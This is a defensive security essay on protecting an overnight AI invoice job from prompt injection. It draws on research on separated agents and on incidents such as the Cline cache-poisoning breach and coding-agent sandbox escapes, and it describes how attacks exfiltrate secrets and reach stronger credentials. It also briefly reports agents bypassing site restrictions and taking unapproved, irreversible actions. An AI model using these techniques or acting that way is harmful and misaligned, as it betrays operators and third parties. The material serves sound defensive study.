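The amount field accounts for more than half of this. An injection can choose any of about 5.5 trillion records, but it can't add a fifth field or make the controller do anything else.

The same bound limits how much a hijacked reader can leak. Suppose a developer put a 256-bit key in the reader's prompt. An attacker could send an invoice with instructions to encode the first 42 bits of the key in the four fields, then another for the next 42 bits, and so on. Six invoices could carry at most 254 bits, so the attacker would need seven. With L3M's three options, leaking the same key would take 162 answers.

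The attacker also has to see the results. A dishonest supplier sees the amount of each payment it receives, and the amount alone carries 23.25 bits, so 12 payments would be enough. A nightly batch of 2,000 invoices is more than large enough for either attack. The model that reads the invoices must therefore hold no secrets, including other suppliers' prices, the previous invoice and the company's passwords.

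If the attacker could also tell which of 60 seconds the reader finished in, each invoice would carry almost 6 more bits, and six invoices would be enough to leak the key. The controller can prevent this by holding all results until the run ends. Eisenach and colleagues note that when an agent holds private data, padding every message to a fixed length of k bytes limits each one to 8k bits, but the number and timing of the messages can carry information too. They add that L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

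### False values of the right type

The risk can be high even when the number of bits is low. A falsified total of €18,400 is within the permitted range, so it would pass the controller's checks as easily as a broker's. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they defend against, and Eisenach and colleagues note that their reader can still wrongly answer "no".

The controller therefore also needs the purchase order, which the company wrote before the invoice arrived. The controller can require that the supplier, amount and currency match an open order, then close the order so that a second copy of the invoice fails this check. If the company also records deliveries, the controller can check that the goods arrived. An electricity invoice may have no purchase order, so it needs another check, such as a comparison with earlier bills or review by a clerk.

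Matching also reduces the information an invoice can carry. If each supplier has three open orders, an accepted record identifies one of 1,500 orders and one of 365 dates, so it carries about 19 bits instead of 42. Transmitting a 256-bit key would take at least 14 accepted invoices, and the attacker would have to find enough open orders to match.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts a quarantined reader in front of an agent's long-term memory. The acting model can see untrusted content only after a person or another model has approved the exact value. Jiang, Bai and colleagues proved two guarantees about what can reach the acting model and its sensitive tools, and checked the core of the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. But they state that trust in their system means "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness", so an approved bank account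 number can still be the wrong one. In an unattended job, the approver would have to be a model or a program, and the guarantees don't cover its mistakes.

### What the separation costs

Separation makes many tasks harder to complete. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on two benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents on office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with injections in the tools' output. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix bugs in real software projects, and the researchers added injections to the bug reports. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for AgentDojo and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for SWE-bench.

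| Benchmark | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench | Strict separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many tasks as the undefended agent. To save computing time, Hu and colleagues let CaMeL retry three times instead of the usual ten, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to it. They put its original result at about 35%. Strict separation completed none of the SWE-bench tasks because the model that repaired the code received no information from the bug report.

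CaMeL does worst when a task's next step depends on what the agent has just read, because it writes its plan before it starts reading. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of such tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Jiang and colleagues cite it as showing that CaMeL completed none of them.

Separation can also use more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports token use for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A design based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. One based on FIDES, a system that labels data by trust and confidentiality, had an overhead of 29.6 times because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

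The invoice job should lose much less. Its programmer has already written the plan, and the job needs only one call to the reader per invoice. The main drawback is that some invoices won't fit the four fields. If 3% don't fit, a clerk will have 60 to deal with in the morning.

#### Twin Agent's short hints

Twin Agent recovers the lost usefulness by letting some free text pass from one agent to another. The first agent reads everything but can't act, and the second acts but can't read untrusted material. At each step, the reading agent looks at what the acting agent has done and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 on AgentDojo. The hint needs to contain only what the acting agent is missing for its next step. A separate detector blocks hints that look like injections.

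The design assumes that attackers need long texts to hijack a strong model. Hu and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench with an attack that adapted to their defence. They used another model to refine 20 malicious hints, then put instructions in the bug reports telling the reading agent to copy one. When tested alone, the reading agent copied the hint every time. In the full system, malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of 232 tasks, and the acting agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

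When Hu and colleagues ran those 11 tasks five more times each, none of the attacks succeeded. They conclude that the failures were largely random. Random failures still matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 15 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

A hint of 100 ordinary keyboard characters can carry about 657 bits, more than 15 times as many as the invoice record, and the reading agent can send one at every step. Twin Agent also roughly doubled the cost per task at that length. Some losses don't show in its averages. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, for example, the share completed fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Twin Agent is a reasonable choice for repairing software in a sandbox when someone reviews the result, but there is no need to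 give up the stronger limit for the invoice job.

### Tasks that need free text

Some tasks can't fit into a few fields. If a supplier writes to dispute a payment, the company may want one model to summarise the complaint and another to answer it. The summary is free text, so it can carry an injection from the first model to the second. Willison warned against this kind of chaining in his 2023 proposal.

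A planted instruction can still take effect when every agent uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The main agent asked a database agent for the applicants' details, had them summarised, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The main and database agents treated the planted instruction as data. But the main agent put the summary inside its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

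Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the fix. The 0.2% rate shows that the benchmark's attacks rarely used this route, but an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target it. The fix made the agents less useful, but only modestly so with the strongest models.

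Another solution is to have the reader choose from a fixed list instead of writing a summary. For a disputed payment, it could pick one of ten complaint types, which carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and the controller could send a prepared reply. Jacob and colleagues use a similar scheme for bug reports, in which the reader returns the bug type, file numbers and line numbers, and the agent that repairs the code works from those. Such a scheme can lose a detail that nobody thought to include.

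If the details matter, the model that reads the files can write a summary for a clerk. The company should show the summary as plain text without links or images, because opening a link or loading an image can send data to an attacker's server. The company should also keep the summary out of any later prompt to a model with tools.

### A machine-checked analysis

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to analyse which agent designs leak data. Dongol compared an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection lets the attacker tell apart only secrets that some input to the reference agent would also let them tell apart. Information that the task discloses anyway therefore doesn't count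 as a leak.

Three of the cases concern dual-model agents. In each, the quarantined model reads the user's private notes along with an email from the attacker.

| Design | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tags on data | Leaks | The quarantined model can quote the notes in a reply, which the plan sends |
| Tags, and no private value may leave | Secure for every answer the quarantined model might give | The rules block the reply, including an honest one |
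| Tags, but the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the answer | Leaks | Both numbers are public, but the choice between them can reveal something about the notes |

The untagged design leaks because the quarantined model receives the attacker's text and a secret together. In the invoice job, the reader receives only the invoice, so its answer can't depend on a company secret. The last design leaks one bit per run, which matches the bound for two options. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to prevent this leak, but Dongol didn't analyse it.

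The secure result depends on what the attacker can see. If an error report that the attacker can read includes the contents of refused messages, the notes can leak. Dongol also assumes that a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, that a trusted program carries it out exactly, and that every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the same monitor. The proofs don't cover timing channels beyond the steps in the model, groups of agents or errors in the plan.

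They also don't cover attacks that make an agent do something harmful without leaking data. A false ledger entry is one example, so the invoice job would still need the purchase-order check even if it met all of Dongol's assumptions.

Isabelle checked all the proofs, about 31,600 lines, so a mismatch between the assumptions and a real system is more likely than a faulty proof. One assumption is that attackers can't write to the sources the agent trusts. The invoice company would violate this assumption if it let suppliers edit their own records through a website, because the controller takes the bank account from those records.

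## How a weak job reaches a stronger job's credentials

If suppliers could edit their own records through a website, an attacker could use that website to redirect a payment without having the payment run's login. The same risk arises whenever a job with few permissions can write something that a job with more permissions later trusts.

| What the jobs share | What the weaker job writes | What the stronger job or person does with it |
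|---|---|---|
| Cache | Saved copies of software packages | Runs them while building a release |
| Output file | A spreadsheet of rejected invoices | Opens it on an office computer, formulas included |
| Queue | A request for a ledger entry | Posts the entry with the ledger login |
| Stored memory | A note that a supplier has changed banks | Adds the note to the prompt of a model with tools |

Restricting the weaker job's own credentials doesn't close this route, as the developers of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, found in February 2026.

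### The issue-sorting job at Cline

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a job to their GitHub project that used Claude to sort incoming issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and the model could run shell commands. The job inserted the issue's title into the prompt, so a stranger could use a prompt injection in the title to run commands on the runner.

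The developers had restricted the job's GitHub token so that it could read the code and edit issues but couldn't change the code. The only other secret the job could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's model, as the security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026). These restrictions protected the source code, and Cline later found no unauthorised changes to it, but they didn't cover the cache.

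GitHub's cache lets jobs save files, such as downloaded packages, for later runs. At the time, every job on a project's default branch (the main version of its code) could write to the same cache, even if the job's steps never used caching. Cline's nightly release job restored its packages from this cache. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could leave altered packages there, a technique GitHub calls cache poisoning, and the release job would run them with its publishing credentials loaded.

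A job couldn't overwrite an existing cache entry, and the sorting job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a project's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker could save enough junk data to push out the genuine entries, then save altered ones under the same names. Khan notes that GitHub ran this clean-up only every 24 hours until 20 November 2025, when it began removing entries immediately. An attacker could then finish the swap within minutes, in a single run.

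The release job looked for an entry whose name contained a fingerprint of the project's package list. According to a comment in its code, the job would reuse the entry only if the list matched exactly. But the fingerprint covered only the list, not the saved packages, so an entry with the right name would pass even if its packages had been altered. Anyone could work out that name from the public code.

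Cline's production release job didn't use the cache, but the nightly job's credentials could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's code-editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, and the same publisher owned the nightly and production versions. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline published both versions of its command-line tool under one package name, so even a token limited to that package could publish both.

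### From the first report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times. He received no substantive reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a Cline npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, it differed from the previous release only in one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw, the agent whose security notices Zhang and colleagues studied. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. The editor extensions were unaffected.

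Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised version in that time. Cline's post-mortem gives no download figure. Likhith's figure is plausible because a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts the package's usual downloads at around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Automated build machines also download packages, so probably fewer than 4,000 people were affected.

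Cline describes the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith considers it dangerous to install secretly, since it can run commands and keep a background service running. But Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that this installation didn't set up or start the service. The intruder could have used the same token to publish a program that stole users' passwords.

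### A revocation that missed the exposed token

Cline had tried to revoke the npm token on 9 February, but someone deleted the wrong one. The team then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token wasn't listed there and kept working for another eight days.

During that time, on 10 February, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had valid npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline (OpenVSX is one of the two extension marketplaces), and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that all previously issued tokens were revoked and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit could show only that nobody had yet misused the token to publish, whereas a single request made with the old token would have shown that it still worked.

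Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing, npm's form of workload identity federation. The unauthorised release came from an ordinary account and lacked the usual signed record of where it was built, so StepSecurity's monitor flagged it within 14 minutes. Cline's post-mortem suggests these signed records began only with version 2.4.0, the corrected release. Either way, npm still accepted the old token. Plate advises turning off publishing with traditional tokens as well as turning on trusted publishing. Cline now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials and says it has no long-lived npm tokens left.

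The developers of Trivy, a security scanner, had a similar failure a month later. Attackers stole a privileged token in late February 2026, and the team replaced its credentials on 1 March, but Aqua Security reports that some old ones remained valid. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the replacement took a few days, and that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets during that time. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of its GitHub add-on, so that projects requesting any of those versions received code that stole credentials.

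### What is known about the intruder's entry point

Cline's post-mortem confirms that an outsider used the exposed token. It explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through the sorting job, but not how it was actually stolen.

The evidence that the intruder came in this way is circumstantial. Khan tested the prompt injection on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted command every time. He also found unusual failures in Cline's real nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which resembled the traces left by his own publicly available cache-poisoning tool. He thought the sorting job was the most obvious entry point but said it was unclear.

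In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Someone had opened it in Cline's project on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published, and closed it five minutes later under the title "user error". Its original title contained a prompt injection that closely followed one in Khan's public test copy. According to Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan later said that a different actor had found his test there and used it to get Cline's credentials.

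The recovered issue is strong evidence that someone attacked the sorting job, and the nightly failures a few days later are consistent with the next step of the attack. But Bargury couldn't recover the scripts that the issue was written to make the runner download, and nobody has published a log of the token leaving the nightly job. Bargury attributes the issue and the npm release to the same person with high confidence. That seems too confident, because the token could have changed hands in the three weeks between the two.

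### Cache poisoning after Cline

Short-lived credentials would have stopped a thief from keeping Cline's token for weeks, but they don't stop cache poisoning. The TanStack attack in May 2026, in which an attacker took an identity token from a runner's memory, also went through a shared cache. According to the National Vulnerability Database, the attacker started from a badly configured job that outsiders could trigger with a proposed code change. They poisoned the cache without altering the publishing job, and released malicious versions of 42 packages under TanStack's genuine identity. A monitor that checked only for releases under the wrong identity, as happened with Cline, would have missed them.

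GitHub changed the cache the following month. According to *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), if a job runs in the default branch's context and someone outside the project can trigger it, the job can now read that branch's cache but not write to it. Opening an issue is such a trigger, so the change should block the route from Cline's sorting job.

However, the rule depends on what starts a job, not on what the job reads, and scheduled jobs can still write to the cache. If a project sorted its new issues on a nightly schedule, the model would read the same strangers' text, and an injection could still poison the cache. The owner of such a job has to keep it away from the release job's cache some other way, such as by running it in a separate project.

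### Programs that trust a sandboxed agent's files

The stronger program doesn't have to be another scheduled job. In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven ways around the limits on four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent usually wrote something that a program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe, and almost never had to break the sandbox directly.

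| Product | What the agent wrote or used | What acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A project's Python interpreter | Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name | Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A settings file in Claude Code's format | Cursor's system for automatic commands | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A file of editor tasks | The editor's task runner | Judged hard to exploit |
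| Codex | A Git command that the product approved by name | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The local connection to Docker | Docker's background service | Fixed |
| Antigravity | A macOS feature missing from the list of forbidden ones | macOS | Judged hard to exploit |

A separate post in the series (Cohen, 2026) describes a flaw in how Cursor handled the Claude Code settings file. In this file, a project can name a command to run whenever the agent finishes its turn, and Cursor supported the format for compatibility. The sandboxed agent was allowed to write files in the project, so it could create this one. When its turn ended, Cursor ran the command outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions and without asking for approval. In Cohen's harmless test, the command opened the calculator. Cursor's advisory rated the flaw's severity 8.5.

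Cohen openly told the agent to create the file. A hidden instruction in a project's documentation could also tell it to, but this test doesn't show how often a model would comply. Google rated its two flaws as difficult to exploit because the user would first have to trust a hostile project or be tricked in some other way. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned project is an everyday risk with these tools. Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers, but the vendors' fixes support its technical findings.

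These flaws affect developers' computers, where an editor and its extensions run beside the agent. An overnight server runs fewer such programs, but a backup tool, a search indexer or a later build step may read the same folders. Google's objection is also weaker for an unattended job that opens every file it receives, because an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to trust a file.

### Keeping the invoice job's permissions apart

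The company should list everything each job can write and find out which other programs read it. If a stronger job reads something that a weaker job can write, the company should give them separate copies or remove the weaker job's write access. A weaker job can safely read what a stronger job writes, as long as the files contain no secrets. For example, the parser can use a read-only package folder, but a separate program that never opens suppliers' files should build that folder. Cline stopped using the cache in every job that handles publishing credentials. This makes builds slower, but a few extra minutes matter little for a nightly release.

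Some handovers are unavoidable because the parser has to return text and the controller has to request ledger entries. The receiving program should treat the data it receives as untrusted, even though it comes from the company's own software. The program that posts to the ledger should check the four fields and the purchase order itself, since a hijacked controller could skip its own checks. It should never load code or settings from a folder that the controller can write to. The list of rejected invoices should be plain text, so that a supplier's name can't become a spreadsheet formula on the clerk's computer.

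#### Separate identities for separate jobs

Khan recommended that Cline publish its nightly version under a different package name, with a credential limited to that name, and use a separate publisher account on the marketplaces. The invoice company can do the same with its test and production ledgers by giving each its own login that doesn't work on the other. Two logins with different names aren't enough if both work on the production ledger.

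A weak job can also get stronger credentials if its account can act as other accounts. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a case in Google's Gemini CLI project, where an issue-sorting job used workload identity federation to reach Google's cloud. The job's tool allowlist used an old setting name that the current software ignored, so the agent could run any command and read the file used to obtain cloud tokens. The job's account could create tokens for every other service account in the cloud project, including one that could change most of the project's resources.

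Lisichkin demonstrated the attack on a copy of the job after relaxing the agent's instructions. The test therefore confirms that the permissions were faulty, but not how easily the original agent would have obeyed. Google said it used the affected cloud project only as a sandbox for sorting issues, but the excessive permission came from a public set-up script that Google offered to other organisations. Google has since limited the account to creating tokens for itself. Companies that ran the old script should check whether their accounts still have the wider permission.

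#### Testing a revocation

Cline now tests revocation against the credential itself instead of relying on a management page. If the invoice company suspects a theft, it could replace its credentials in this order:

1. Stop every job that uses the affected credentials.
2. Take the old credential from where the job stores it, make a harmless request with it, and confirm that the request works.
3. Revoke that credential and all others the intruder could have read.
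4. Repeat the request with each old credential until the service refuses it.
5. Issue new credentials and restart the jobs.

The request in step 2 guards against mistaking a network fault or a mistyped key for a successful revocation. Taking the credential from the job's own storage avoids Cline's mistake of revoking the wrong token. Waiting until step 5 to issue new credentials prevents the problem at Trivy, where an attacker could have used an old token to read the new secrets. The company should send both requests from the office server, because the IP allowlist might refuse a request from elsewhere even if the old credential still works.

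## How much an unattended job may do without approval

Separate logins and a tested way to revoke them limit what an intruder can reach, but the invoice job still changes the ledger at night with nobody checking each entry. The job's owner has to decide which changes it may make without approval.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

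- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't run on its own, and Meta requires at least human approval or "another reliable means of validation". A new session starts with an empty context, so text that a stranger planted in the previous session doesn't carry over.

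Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read mail from untrusted senders, access private data, and send mail to anyone without approval. To prevent this, the owner can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it without real data, limit its replies to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft.

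The original invoice job has all three properties. It opens strangers' files (A), holds the supplier table and the ledger login (B), and posts entries and sends mail (C). The company can't give up A because invoices come from outside, and the job needs B and C to book them. The redesigned job divides the properties between two parts. The quarantined reader has only A, while the program that posts entries has B and C and receives four checked values instead of the invoice.

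Those values still come from a stranger, so A still partly applies to the posting program. The program satisfies the rule only if the purchase-order check counts as a reliable means of validation. The check probably does count for invoices that have a purchase order, because the company wrote the order before the invoice arrived.

### Harm with only two properties

The rule's diagram, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too generous. GitHub's *Under the hood* points out that a hijacked agent without any secrets can still flood a project with pointless issues or add objectionable links. An invoice job with properties A and C but no private data could likewise send suppliers thousands of absurd questions.

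Meta describes the rule more carefully in its text than in the diagram, writing that it prevents the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection and supplements least privilege without replacing it. Property B also covers sensitive systems, so a job that can post to a real ledger has B even if it can't read any private data. This answers part of the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what the owner considers sensitive. An owner who failed to classify the ledger as sensitive would count only two properties and let the job run without approval.

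An agent with B and C can also do harm without an attacker, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. In October 2026 Anthropic reported unintended actions by its Claude models during testing and internal use. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the models submitted forms they shouldn't have, got around restrictions on public data and used basic software flaws to run commands. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

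GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. A filter for hostile text wouldn't have prevented the removal, because there was no hostile text to block. Limiting what an agent can do without approval works whether the cause is an attacker or a mistake.

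### Staged writes in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on a project's runners, for example to write tests or fix documentation overnight. GitHub described its security design in March 2026 and has since published a detailed draft, the *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026). The design assumes that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. It relies on staged writes, in which a job proposes changes and a separate program checks them before making them.

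1. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to the project. A firewall limits its network traffic, and a proxy outside the container adds the key for model calls.
2. To open an issue or propose a code change, the agent calls a tool that only adds a line to a file. Nothing changes in the project yet.
3. After the agent stops, GitHub's storage passes the file to separate jobs.
4. A second AI model examines the proposed changes and returns a verdict.
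5. If the verdict is good, a job with permission to write, but with no agent in it, runs fixed checks and makes the changes.

The specification sets the order of the fixed checks. The invoice company could use the same order in the program that posts entries.

| GitHub's check | Equivalent for a ledger entry |
|---|---|
| The request has the right form | The four fields hold permitted values |
| The number of requests of each type is within its limit | The number and total value of entries are within their limits |
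| The text contains no dangerous content | The posting program writes the description itself |
| Links lead only to permitted sites | The entry contains no links |
| The target project is on the allowlist | The target is this company's ledger |
| References lead to real items | The purchase order exists and is open |

If one request fails, GitHub's program rejects it and continues with the others. If the agent proposes too many changes of one type, the program rejects the whole batch. For instance, an owner might permit three proposed code changes per run. Some riskier operations, including assigning work to another agent, have a default limit of one. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that without such a limit, one agent could start three others, each of which could start three more.

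The AI check in step 4 looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the system blocks all changes if the check finds a threat or fails to run. By default the check uses the same AI engine as the agent, and it reads text that a stranger may have influenced, so an injection that fooled the agent might fool the check too. The check is a useful extra filter, but the fixed checks and the lack of write permission are better protection because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

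#### What the design gives up

GitHub describes keeping secrets from the agent as a trade-off between security and usefulness. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other programs that are already on the runner. Reinstalling them inside the container would duplicate work and require more permitted network destinations. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The list of covered folders, like other lists of forbidden files, can miss a secret. An invoice parser needs far fewer programs, so its owner can start with an empty sandbox and add only those.

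The proxy protects the key but does not prevent its misuse. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to check which code inside the container is calling it. Hostile code there could presumably make model calls at the owner's expense.

Files the agent leaves behind can also mislead the job with write permission, as in the attacks on coding agents that Pillar published. In the specification's example, the agent creates a folder whose Git settings name a different project, to get the later job to publish from it. GitHub's program first consults a list of folders fixed before the agent started, and it checks the target project against an allowlist. The system also keeps separate caches for runs with different levels of trust, which addresses the kind of cache poisoning that exposed Cline's credentials.

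GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still propose something plausible but wrong within its limits, such as a false total on an otherwise valid entry in the invoice job. The controls are also configurable, according to GitHub's *gh aw*, so an owner can weaken them. The March article reports no attack tests, so it supports the reasoning behind the design but doesn't show how often the design works.

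### A limit on the loss from one run

The invoice company can limit its losses without knowing how often an attack will succeed. Suppose the posting program accepts at most N entries a night, none larger than m, with a combined total of at most T. The most that a captured run can post is then:

largest loss per run = the smaller of N × m and T

If a run can post 2,000 entries of up to €500 each, with no limit on their total, an attacker who takes control of it could post €1,000,000. A €10,000 limit on the total cuts this to 1%, even if the model follows every injected instruction it reads.

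The limit on each entry does little by itself, because an attacker can split a large sum into many small ones. The run total applies to only one night. If nobody notices the fraud for seven nights, the company could lose €70,000, so it needs a weekly or monthly total as well.

The posting program has to keep the running total itself, since a hijacked controller could report a false one. It also has to save the total to disk, or the job would get a new allowance each time it crashed and restarted. If several entries can arrive at once, the program should reserve each amount before posting, so that two entries can't both use the last €500. It has to convert amounts in dollars or pounds to euros before adding them.

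#### Fitting the limit to real invoices

A total limit of €10,000 across 2,000 invoices allows an average of only €5 each, so applying it to every invoice would stop the job almost at once. The packaging supplier's €1,840 invoice would also exceed the €500 limit. The company could raise both limits, but that would increase the possible loss.

A better solution is to apply the limits only to invoices that have no purchase order. When an invoice matches an open order and a delivery record, the company has already agreed to the price and received the goods, so an attacker gains little by getting the entry posted. The job can post the €1,840 entry without approval if it matches. If 40 of the night's invoices have no order and average €200, they total €8,000, which is within the limit.

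GitHub's rule of refusing a whole batch is useful here too. Under this rule, the posting program would add up all the staged entries before posting any, and hold every one if the total exceeded €10,000. An attacker who submitted €1,000,000 of false entries would then get none of them posted, whereas a program that posted entries until it reached the limit would still post €10,000 of them. A patient attacker who stays below the limit can still take up to €10,000. Another drawback is that an unusually busy night also sends every invoice without an order to a clerk.

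A job can do harm that can't be measured in money or reversed by correcting the accounts, such as leaking a supplier table or sending an insulting email to every supplier. To limit this harm, the company has to cap the number of records the job can read and messages it can send.

### Which actions need a person

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and whether anyone can reverse them. The designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided for itself could be talked out of asking. The guidance gives deleting critical records as an example of an action that needs approval. For the invoice job, the rules might be:

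| Action | Allowed without approval? |
|---|---|
| Entry that matches an open order and a delivery | Yes |
| Entry without an order, up to €500 | Yes, within the run total |
| Larger entry without an order | No |
| New supplier or changed bank account | No |
| Standard question to the address in the supplier's record | Yes, one per invoice |
| Deletion of an entry or a log record | No |

A change to a bank account needs approval even if no money moves that night, because it redirects every later payment. Neither limit on entries would catch this.

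#### What the approver sees

The approver should see the invoice as an image, the values the job will post if approved, and the purchase order if there is one. For a change of bank details, the screen should show the old and new account numbers and how the request arrived. The screen should take its facts from the company's records, because a model's explanation of why the change is reasonable could come from the attacker.

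The approval must also apply to exactly what the approver saw. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested an early version of an approval system that checked a description of the approved action but not the file that would run. An attacker could therefore get a harmless file approved and then replace it. Two of seven variations of this attack deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and none of the seven worked.

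A later version let an attacker use the same approval twice. The fix was to make the executing program record each approval as used. In the invoice job, an approval for €1,840 should likewise cover only one entry, with the approved supplier, date and amount.

#### Approval fatigue

People who approve many routine requests may stop reading them. Meta cautions that users may blindly confirm a warning, and Jing calls humans "persuadable", but neither measured how often people approve a harmful request. The closest evidence is the small study in which none of the 15 participants noticed instructions planted in software documentation.

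The time approvals take is reason enough to keep them rare. If a clerk spent 30 seconds on each of 2,000 invoices, the work would take almost 17 hours. If only 60 exceptions needed approval, the clerk could spend two minutes on each and finish in two hours. The company could also measure fatigue directly by occasionally adding false requests to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents them from posting, and counting how many the clerk approves.

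GitHub's specification says manual approval "gates create bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose". GitHub still lets owners require approval for sensitive operations, which seems right. Approval is worth the delay for a few changes to bank details each month, but not for every routine invoice.

Another model could approve some actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests having several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Two copies of one model may also accept the same false invoice. Where a purchase order exists, a simple program that compares the invoice with it is therefore a better check.

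#### When nobody answers

Usually nobody is available at 1 a.m. to approve a job's request. Jing's system treats a request as refused if nobody answers within a fixed time, and the log doesn't attribute the refusal to any person. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise advises designers to make agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a human.

The invoice job should leave the entry staged for the morning and continue with the next invoice. If a request is still waiting after, say, three days, the system can remind a second person, but it should never approve the entry automatically. If it did, an attacker could send a false invoice just before a holiday and wait for the deadline to pass. This rule will occasionally make a payment late, but the company can usually put that right.

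### A test of separated duties

Jing's study measured the combined effect of such controls. Accountants use separation of duties to prevent one person from both proposing and approving a payment. Jing applied this principle to an agent with four roles: a planner proposes an action, a policy gate allows or blocks it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so its decision doesn't depend on which model proposed the action.

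The benchmark's 313 cases included 54 harmless tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, for instance by writing a file's path in an unusual way. Five of the disguised commands couldn't have run on any system, so the attack rates below cover the other 117.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
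| All four roles, no sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

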